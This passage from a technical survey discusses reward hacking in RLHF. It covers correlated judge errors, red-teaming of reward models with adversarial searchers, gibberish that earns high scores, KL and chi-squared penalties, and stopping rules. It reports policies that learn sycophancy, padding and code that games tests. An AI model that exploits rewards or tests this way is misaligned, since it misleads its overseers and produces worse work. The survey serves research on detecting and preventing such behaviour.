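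Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Teaching this required a strict judge that rejected many answers, and judges from different developers tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only 12 about such capitals that the untrained model answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. After training, two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss.

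### Measuring shared errors

A developer can estimate how much independent information an ensemble contains. Let J be the number of members and ρ the average correlation between their errors. If the errors have equal variance σ², the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J],

which is the same as for J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. As J grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ.

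*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Five were equivalent to 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

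The example with a 20% chance of a shared error is therefore realistic. Its models' errors have a correlation of 0.32, which makes five models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

A developer should also count how often all the members of the ensemble are wrong at once, because ensembles with the same average correlation can differ in how often this happens. The sample should include answers from both the policy in training and the reference policy.

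All of this requires knowing which answers are good. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the reward models' scores cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If an answer's true quality is one point lower and every model's error is one point higher, the scores stay the same. Disagreement between the models can help a developer search for errors that only some of them make, but the models can also agree on a high score for a bad answer.

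An outside measure of quality adds its own errors. If it overrates an answer, all the members appear to underrate it, so noise in the measure looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab's remedy uses two outside measures whose errors are unrelated:

1. Subtract the first measure from the ensemble's score for each answer.
2. Do the same with the second measure.
3. Compute the covariance of the two differences across answers to the same prompt.

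Noise that affects only one difference cancels on average, which leaves the variance of the ensemble's own error. In simulations, the estimate was within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

The two measures should work in different ways. For example, one could be an exact check and the other a separate judge. On open-ended prompts, the two reward models that Afrin and Shihab tried as outside measures had a correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them measured quality poorly. A formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. Theirs was not useful with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

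### Choosing and paying for different members

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges, including the three rules above, to choose one of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. None reliably selected more correct answers than the plain mean. The policy solved few of the problems, so small differences would have been hard to detect. Still, these results and those of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that developers should spend more effort on finding members that differ from one another than on tuning the rule that combines them.

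| What differs between members | Extra cost | Errors they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | One fine-tuning run per member | Errors from pretraining and from the preference data |
| Pretraining | New pretraining runs, or access to other developers' models | Errors from the preference data and from similar pretraining text |
| Preference data | New comparisons for each member | Biases common to all the annotators |
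| Type of judge | More computation or human time per answer | Mistakes the judge makes when solving the task itself |

Using existing models from several developers is usually the cheapest way to vary pretraining, but those models can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so a panel of the strongest available models may be less diverse than it looks.

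Splitting one set of comparisons among the reward models is a poor way to vary their training data. Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full set because models trained on less data performed worse. Collecting separate comparisons from groups of annotators with different biases would add more variety, but it would also cost more.

It may be worth paying people to judge a small share of answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3. These figures do not show how closely human errors correlate with the models' errors, so a developer would have to measure that separately.

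For tasks with definite answers, it makes sense to average a few similar reward models to reduce noise, and also to require a judge that solves the problem itself to accept the answer. That judge will reject some good answers when its own solution is wrong.

 

Scoring each answer with five full-sized models takes about five times the computation of using one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from a single reward model, which avoids the extra memory and computation. But a single model has only one pretraining run, so this method cannot replace the diversity in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

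Weight averaging is another way to save computation. The developer fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point, then averages their parameters instead of their scores. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. However, it gives only one score per response, so the developer cannot take the minimum score or penalize disagreement. The original models also cannot differ in pretraining, because they share a starting point.

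*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) varies this idea by making eight copies of some layers inside one reward model. One copy is always active, and the others can specialize in different kinds of prompt during training. A weighted average then merges the copies back into a model of ordinary size. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that used four or six specialized copies at a time generally reached higher gold scores than both ordinary weight averaging and ensembles of four models under any of the three rules. Their scores still declined after peaking.

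## Searching for the reward model's errors before training

An ensemble can disagree about an answer, and a new comparison can correct its score, only after someone has written the answer. If the reference policy almost never produces a certain kind of overrated answer, the defender has to go looking for it, preferably before the policy in training finds it. Deliberately attacking one's own system in this way is called red-teaming. For a reward model, it is a loop:

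1. Search for answers that score higher than they deserve.
2. Confirm that those answers are bad.
3. Add comparisons that the bad answers lose, and retrain the reward model.
4. Search again, this time against the new reward model.

The second step needs information from outside the reward model, because the best answers also get high scores.

### What drives the search

The simplest search is ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model, run for longer than usual. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues tried this on three leading reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Human judges compared each resulting answer with one the reward model scored lower, and agreed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in only 18% to 24% of cases. Most of the high-scoring answers were good, with minor quirks.

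Their own method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to direct the search. It trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores low. An answer y earns

R₁(y) − λ · R₂(y)

if the target's score, R₁, is above the average for the reference policy's answers to that prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. Both scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is between 8 and 12.

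The large λ keeps the search from favoring answers that both models score highly, which may well be good. Suppose the two models score one answer 1 and −1.5, and another 6 and 3. With λ = 1, the second answer earns more (3 against 2.5). With λ = 10, the first earns 16 and the second −24. In a test with known gold scores, weighting the two models equally reduced the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%.

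The formula also steers the search away from errors that the two models share. If both models give a bad answer the same high score s, the formula gives that answer (1 − λ)s, or −9s at λ = 10, so the search avoids the largest shared errors most.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search without a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad answers. At each step it takes that policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that maximizes

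r(answer so far) + α · log π⁻(token),

where r is the reward model under attack, π⁻ is the probability that the reversed policy gives the token, and α sets how much fluency counts. The result should be a bad answer with an undeservedly high score. REFORM also runs the search the other way, steering a good policy towards low scores, to find good answers that the reward model underrates. The reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

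Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. The first, the Hacker, starts as a copy of the reference policy and maximizes

r(y) + λ · log A(y) − β · KL(Hacker ‖ π₀).

A(y) comes from the second model, the Auditor, a small network that estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good. Its input is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, the numbers from which the last layer computes the score. At A = 0.9 the Hacker loses 0.1λ, and at A = 0.05 it loses 3λ. The Hacker therefore has to find errors that the Auditor does not yet detect, and the Auditor then trains on them. The Auditor also keeps training on stored earlier answers that it had trouble detecting, so that it does not forget them.

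### Confirming that the answers are bad

None of these methods has a person check each answer before training on it. Each relies on an assumption instead.

Adv-RM is based on the assumption that unusually strong disagreement means low quality. It keeps an answer only if the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's answers. In the test with gold scores, the assumption held for the answers the search produced, where disagreement and quality had a correlation of −0.70, compared with only −0.05 among ordinary answers.

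Bukharin and colleagues had people judge 50 pairs for each of the three reward models, and these judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the errors. At the lowest rate, 1,000 unchecked pairs would include about 210 in which people disagree that the supposedly worse answer is worse. Language models can't dependably replace these judges. For the reward model with the 83% rate, one language model confirmed 71% of the errors and another only 24%.

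REFORM assumes that an answer is as good or bad as the policy that wrote it. It keeps a bad answer only if the reward model scores it higher than the good answer from the original comparison. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to evaluate the method but not to screen the training examples. They suggest adding human judgements in practice, and the need for them is clear from one of their "good" answers, which refuses a request for a prank but is so garbled that parts make no sense.

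Beigi and colleagues label the Hacker's answers with a suspicion score,

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the one people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C compares two directions in the reward model's internal representation, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions are the same. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer has more of what people preferred, and S is only 0.2. If C is 0.2, its extra score comes from something else, and S is 1.6.

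This measure worked as well as labels based on task-specific checks. But if annotators preferred flattery, an even more flattering answer moves in the direction they preferred, so the measure doesn't flag it as an error. The paper acknowledges that errors of this kind, and flaws in the preference data generally, may need other remedies.

For a task with definite answers, a developer can run audits instead of relying on these assumptions. For open-ended tasks, having people judge at least a sample of the answers before retraining would show how many of the labels are wrong.

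### Effects on later training

Adv-RM adds about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, then trains a new reward model from scratch. Each comparison pairs a reference answer that scored above average with an answer from the search, and the search answer is always labeled as worse. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The main gain was this stability, as the best quality reached during training rose only slightly in the test with gold scores.

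The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of a reward model and policy. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

REFORM adds new comparisons equal to about 10% of the original number. The researchers then measured how much accuracy the reward model lost when another model padded the test answers, or capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them. In the published version of the paper, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These figures come from retraining on all the data. When the researchers continued training the old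 reward model on the new examples alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, barely better than chance.

Policies trained against REFORM's reward model wrote slightly less harmful answers with similar readability. But the reinforcement-learning runs stopped early, so they do not show how the reward model would hold up under long training.

Beigi and colleagues still use the Auditor during the real training run, multiplying each answer's reward by A(y) raised to a power γ of 2 or 3. In their tests, A averaged 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. At γ = 2, answers with those values keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The table compares policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

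| Training | Sycophantic answers | Average summary length (tokens) | Programs that game the tests | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
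| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced all three shortcuts more than Adv-RM did. This is consistent with Adv-RM missing errors that its two reward models share, since models trained on the same data are likely to both overrate flattering or long answers.

The Auditor did better still, which may be because it uses information that the score discards. Good answers and exploits had nearly the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89, but very different internal representations. Beigi and colleagues instead say that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer. That explanation is less likely, because a retrained reward model also scores every answer and the Auditor is just as fixed during the real run.

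A developer who copies this method has to choose the zero point of the scores carefully. Bradley-Terry training leaves that point arbitrary, but it matters once the Auditor multiplies the scores. If a suspicious answer scores −3, multiplying by 0.04 raises its reward to −0.12.

### Putting errors into words

These searches produce examples, but someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Describing that shared behaviour in words lets a person decide whether it is bad and lets a developer write varied corrections for it.

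*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to describe why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test a description, a second language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Only 48% of the best version's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's on the same reward model.

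The method examined 50 pairs of answers scored by another reward model and found six possible shortcuts, including padding, restating details from the user's question, and adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges. The researchers then retrained that reward model on comparisons in which the worse answer used one of these shortcuts. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to shortcuts, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of general preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from having more data.

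The two edits show that a behaviour changes the score, but not that the behaviour is bad. Adding an uncertainty range, for example, can improve an answer. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) therefore searches for behaviours that the reward model favours but an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. One language model proposes behaviours, others rewrite answers to test them, and the next round tries variations of the most promising proposals.

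A search across 20 topics found 17 candidate biases in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Ten met both conditions on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to propose spelling errors, then doubled words, then extra spaces and finally triple spaces.

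In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected shortcut as a short program that returns true or false for a text, for instance by counting list items. They then run the program on a whole dataset to check whether the feature predicts the label. To test whether a trained classifier uses the feature, they remove it from some examples and see if the predictions change. Of ten features that predicted the labels in a collection of sentence pairs, the classifier BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. A correlation in the data is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut.

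Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the first stage of UNMASK on the preference data in RewardBench 2, without a reward model. They found that features including length, formatting and markdown headers predicted which answer was preferred. A developer could then test whether an actual reward model relies on these features. The programs cannot express everything, however, and the paper gives topic and style as examples of what they miss.

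### Asking the policy to declare its exploits

Another proposal has the policy explain its own exploits. Before the real run, the developer does a trial run with a prompt telling the model to look for unintended exploits, use them, and write "CHEAT:" and an explanation each time. Reinforcement learning makes exploits more common, as usual, but now the developer can find them with a text search. The developer checks which ones are real, fixes them, and continues until no new ones appear. The developer can also give extra reward for real exploits and a small penalty for false alarms. The real run then uses an ordinary prompt.

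This approach suits verifiers best. If a developer reads that the model plans to change the tests so that they always pass, the developer can block access to the tests. A reward model is harder to fix, because knowing that flattery earns a high score does not stop annotators from liking it.

The method worked in one training environment but has had little testing elsewhere. It also depends on the model finding the exploit through reasoning. A model can become more flattering without ever working out that flattery is rewarded, and it is unlikely to report a habit it already had before training.

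### High scores for meaningless text

Most of these searches stay close to fluent text. Adv-RM begins with an ordinary language model, the Hacker has a KL penalty, and REFORM considers only the five most likely tokens at each step. With ten or more tokens, REFORM found more bad answers with high scores, but the answers were less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang stayed with five to keep meaningless text out of the training data, knowing they would miss some errors.

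In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that the same Skywork reward model would score highly, without requiring it to be readable. In their most successful search, the meaningless text scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for reference answers written by GPT-5. All 800 of the texts they evaluated scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, and none beat a reference answer. A search limited to fluent answers would have missed this error, and so would a test with random tokens.

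A KL penalty offers some protection. At β = 0.2, a lead of 26 points multiplies an answer's odds by about 10⁵⁷, but a string of ten tokens that each have a one-in-a-million chance would still be unlikely, because its initial probability is only 10⁻⁶⁰. The protection is weaker for repetitive text, including some of the text in these attacks, because such text becomes easier for a language model to predict as it goes on. A developer who uses no KL penalty, as in Zhang and colleagues' search, doesn't have this protection.

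### What an empty search proves

If a developer checks 30,000 randomly sampled answers from the reference policy and finds no example of a recognizable shortcut, they can be 95% confident that the shortcut appears in fewer than one in 10,000 of the policy's answers.

Training can still make much rarer shortcuts common. A shortcut that scores s points more than ordinary answers makes up half of the optimal policy's answers if it made up about exp(−s/β) of the original policy's answers. To have a 95% chance of sampling it before training, one needs to draw about 3 · exp(s/β) answers.

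| Shortcut's lead in score | Answers needed at β = 0.5 | Answers needed at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 165 | 66,000 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 9.8 million |
| 4 points | 8,900 | 1.5 billion |

Sampling can rule out the dangerous cases with reasonable effort when the KL penalty is strong, but often can't when the penalty is weak, especially if people have to read the answers.

A trained searcher can reach rare answers much sooner, because each success makes similar answers more likely. But if it finds nothing, that puts no comparable bound on the errors that remain, because its distribution of answers changes as it learns, and it may have settled early on one kind of answer and never tried the others. After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attack found no more errors. Yet in Beigi and colleagues' comparison, a policy trained against an Adv-RM reward model still gamed the tests in 36% of its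 programs.

A search can also find nothing because it can detect only certain kinds of error. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instruction-following, none of UNMASK's 95 candidate features survived the statistical checks. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the data could have no superficial shortcuts, or the programs could be unable to express them.

A search that finds no errors is more informative if the developer has measured how often the method finds known errors. Wang and colleagues did this by planting biases and checking whether their search found them. If a search finds all of 20 planted errors, the developer can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of errors of that type.

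Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a serious error remains. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 9% if it would catch such an error 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it would catch it 30% of the time. The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the real ones, which nobody can check for an unidentified shortcut.

### How capable the searcher must be

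A searcher can be much smaller than the reward model it attacks. Adv-RM used an 8-billion-parameter model to find errors in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters. The errors took no skill to exploit, though. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to answers without punctuation, and another reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt.

Other shortcuts are available only to a capable model, which might write a subtly wrong proof that convinces the judge or a program that recognizes when it is being tested. To find these, the searcher needs to be about as capable as the policy that will be trained, and to have the same tools and computing time. In the train puzzles, for example, GPT-5 mini took shortcuts only when given more computing time, so a search at its low reasoning setting would have made the verifier look safe.

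Training length matters for the same reason. In the controlled experiment on those puzzles, the shortcut became visible only about halfway through training, so a much shorter trial run would probably have missed it. Beigi and colleagues found that the timing depends on the shortcut. In the coding task, true performance collapsed early and abruptly while the reward rose, which a short trial would catch. With sycophancy, the two rose together for a long time before they diverged, so a short trial could miss the problem.

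Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor because, they argue, the Hacker was trying to evade detection and so tested it harder than ordinary training will. This is reasonable if the real policy is no more capable than the Hacker and does not train for much longer. In their experiments, the policy and the Hacker started from the same model. A developer who reuses an old Auditor with a stronger policy cannot rely on this argument.

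It makes sense to start with a small searcher, which takes little compute and can remove the crude errors. A trial run with the full policy can then look for the rest, but it has to last about as long as the real run and will use about as much compute.

### When one patch exposes another error

Fixing one shortcut can make another more common. Suppose shortcut A makes up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers and shortcut B one in 100,000, and both score 2 while ordinary answers score 0. At β = 0.2, A makes up 64% of the optimal policy's answers and B 6%. If the developer patches A so that it scores 0, B's share rises to 18%. The patch still helps, because it cuts the total share of bad answers from 71% to 18%. But a developer who looked only at the first policy might have dismissed B as a minor problem.

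The same thing happens to a searcher, which tends to concentrate on whatever earns the most reward. The loop therefore needs at least a second search, which should start again from the reference policy rather than continue from the last searcher, which has already specialized in an error that no longer works.

A patch can also create a new error. REFORM's garbled refusal entered the training data as a good answer, so it trained the reward model to tolerate garbled text. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge the concern that a reward model trained on such examples might encourage garbled answers, but they argue that the policy will not produce them as long as the initial policy does not and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. The patched reward model therefore depends more on the penalty than the original did.

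A patch for one kind of shortcut also may not work on another. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognized padded answers fairly well, and one trained on padded answers did the same for sycophancy. They valued a good answer above an exploit about 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When either the training or the test involved gamed code, the figure was only 55% to 62%. The shortcuts themselves carried over to other tasks more easily. A Hacker trained only to exploit coding tasks gave sycophantic answers 59% of the time, up from 36%.

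In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, all of which earlier work had tried to fix. They also found new biases, some favouring the writing styles of particular models and others based on the order in which answers appear. A simple correction to the reward model's internal representation reduced some of the biases but not others.

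Each new reward model needs its own search, because errors found in one model do not reliably appear in another. Attacks on one of Bukharin and colleagues' three reward models transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on the two Nemotron models did not transfer between them. Keeping every confirmed error in the training data and testing each new version on all of them at least prevents old errors from returning unnoticed.

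## Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point

Training can find a shortcut that even a thorough search beforehand missed, but a developer can limit the damage by restricting how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The developer doesn't need to be able to describe the shortcut, and has to assume only that the proxy is fairly accurate on the kinds of answer the reference policy gives. The usual restriction is a KL penalty, but a small KL divergence guarantees less than it seems to.

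### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy correlated if its correlation ρ with the true reward is above zero across the reference policy's outputs. In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic in a simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive like people. Cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while everyone behind them waited. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it had almost no effect on the correlation.

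A bound on the damage follows from the definition. Let s(y) be the proxy reward of answer y and v(y) its true reward, both measured in standard deviations from their averages over the reference policy's answers. We can split the true reward into a part that the proxy captures and a part that it misses:

v(y) = ρ · s(y) + √(1 − ρ²) · e(y).

Over the reference policy's answers, e has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with s. Averaging over a new policy π gives

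true gain = ρ · proxy gain + √(1 − ρ²) · Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) · e(y).

Only the last sum is unknown. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it cannot be lower than −√χ², where

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Therefore

true gain ≥ ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a similar bound that divides by ρ. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains against the worst reward that fits the correlation, and slightly tightens the bound by subtracting the squared proxy gain from χ². No version of the bound covers answers that the reference policy never gives, because the correlation doesn't constrain the rewards for those answers.

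### The bound at work

In the earlier example, one answer in 10,000 is worthless but scores 2, while ordinary answers score 0. The proxy is not correlated with the true reward in the required sense, because the only answers it scores differently from the rest are the ones it scores wrongly. To make the example more realistic, suppose that ordinary answers are better on some prompts than on others, so that the proxy and true rewards each vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that ρ is 0.9. A worthless answer still scores two points more than an ordinary answer to the same prompt, though its true reward is one point lower. Worthless answers are so rare that they lower the correlation by less than 0.001.

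| β | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence | Lowest change in true reward the bound allows | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 53 | −3.0 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 5.71 | 4,730 | −28.7 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 9.21 | 9,999 | −41.8 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.2, the square root of the χ² divergence is about 69. Multiplying that by √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.436, gives a possible loss of 30 standard deviations, of which the proxy gain offsets only 1.2.

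The actual loss is much smaller than the bound because the bound also allows for much worse shortcuts. The rare answers could be instructions that wipe the user's disk, 42 standard deviations below average, and ρ could still be 0.9. Measuring ρ on a few hundred answers would not rule this out. In that worst case, the rare answers account for all the disagreement between the two rewards, so a sample without any of them would show a perfect correlation.

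### Why the two divergences disagree about rare answers

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y) over the new policy's answers. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, then subtracts 1. At β = 0.2, the worthless type is about 6,900 times as common as before, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 8.8. If the type had started 100 times rarer and reached the same share, the KL divergence would be 8.9 nats instead of 5.7, while the χ² divergence would be 100 times as large.

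A limit on χ² therefore restricts the growth of rare answers much more than a limit on KL, even when both allow the same ordinary improvement. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, shifting the whole distribution up by 0.83 standard deviations produces a KL divergence of 0.35 nats and a χ² divergence of 1. With those values as the limits, a type of answer that starts at one in 10,000 can reach 6% of answers under the KL limit and 1% under the χ² limit. A type that starts at one in a million can reach 3.6% under the KL limit and 0.1% under the χ² limit.

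Laidlaw and colleagues compared KL and χ² penalties in training, using a gold reward model to supply the true reward. The reference policy's true reward was 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer cannot do. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which is a more useful advantage than its slightly higher reward.

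For agents that act over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions did not improve on the reference policy in this simulation, but penalizing differences in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action in it closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

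A policy that maximizes the bound is never worse than the reference policy, because keeping the reference policy gives a bound of exactly zero. But it isn't guaranteed to be better. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which a better policy exists and no policy has a bound above zero.

### Large errors at almost no KL cost

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then have a very high average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, while its true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

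For example, suppose that one answer in t³ scores above t, for every large t. Their proof raises the share of answers above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. With c = 10:

| t | Share above t before | Share above t after | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million |
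| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The policy gives extreme answers less and less often, but their scores are large enough to keep the average high. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the χ² divergence grows. If scores were light-tailed instead, with a fraction exp(−t) of them above t, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

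Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would move the policy 13 nats from its starting point and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find sequences that raise it more, but a developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the score. In a task where true rewards are extreme, such as trading stocks, a cap would remove the incentive to seek very large gains and avoid very large losses.

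Light-tailed errors alone don't guarantee that weakening the penalty keeps raising the true reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that it does if the errors are also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit. In practice, the errors probably depend on quality. If they are larger for mediocre answers than for excellent ones, for example, selecting for a very high score mostly finds mediocre answers with large errors. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

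### The hacking threshold

If too much optimization does harm, the developer needs to know when to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for best-of-n selection and similar methods. According to its theorem, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the peak is called the hacking threshold.

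Suppose an answer's quality equals its rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that answers with the top 0.01% of scores are worthless and have a quality of −1. When the highest-scoring of n answers is selected, its average quality rises from 0.5 at n = 1 to 0.97 near n = 70, then falls to 0.81 at n = 1,000 and −0.26 at n = 10,000.

However, the theorem is too broad. It covers any bounded true reward, but the pattern can fail if quality changes direction more than once as the proxy score rises. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average quality is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. If there are several shortcuts at different score levels, a developer should not assume that average quality has only one peak.

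HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the threshold, also needs some true rewards. A careful judge scores a sample of answers, and the method uses their ranks and true rewards to compute where the average true reward stops rising. It needs no further judgements, but it can account only for shortcuts that appear in the sample.

### Stopping without seeing the true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a rule for when to stop training that doesn't require knowing the true reward. It uses the earlier geometric picture, in which a policy is a point and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. The developer assumes that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. Training can continue as long as the policy moves in a direction within 90° − θ of the proxy's, because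 the true reward then cannot fall.

Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and start out equally likely. Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, until the worst answer's probability reaches zero and the other two are at 25% and 75%. After that, it can only shift probability from the middle answer to the best one, which is 49° away from the proxy's direction. Continuing is safe if θ, the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, is at most 41°. If θ could be 60°, training has to stop, because the true rewards might be 0, 1.5 and 1. The average true reward would then have risen from 0.83 to 1.13, and further training would lower it to 1. But if the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, stopping here gives an average of 1.75, when continuing would have raised it to 2.

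For a language model, a value of the angle θ is hard to justify. Unlike ρ, θ does not weight answers by how often the reference policy gives them, so the proxy has to be roughly right about all possible text, including gibberish.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for warning signs inside the reward model instead. They train it to keep little information beyond what predicts preferences. During reinforcement learning, they measure how far each answer's internal representation lies from those of the reference policy's answers, and flag the answer if a normal distribution would produce a distance that large less than 1% of the time. A rising share of flagged answers is the signal to stop training. This method misses shortcuts whose internal representations resemble those of the reference policy's answers, and it can flag answers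 that are unusual but good.

If a developer has separate evaluations that track the true reward, it is simpler to stop training when those scores fall. In a simulation, 98% of the runs *EvalStop* (2026) flagged for reward hacking were in fact hacking the reward, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy runs.

### Staying where the reward model has data

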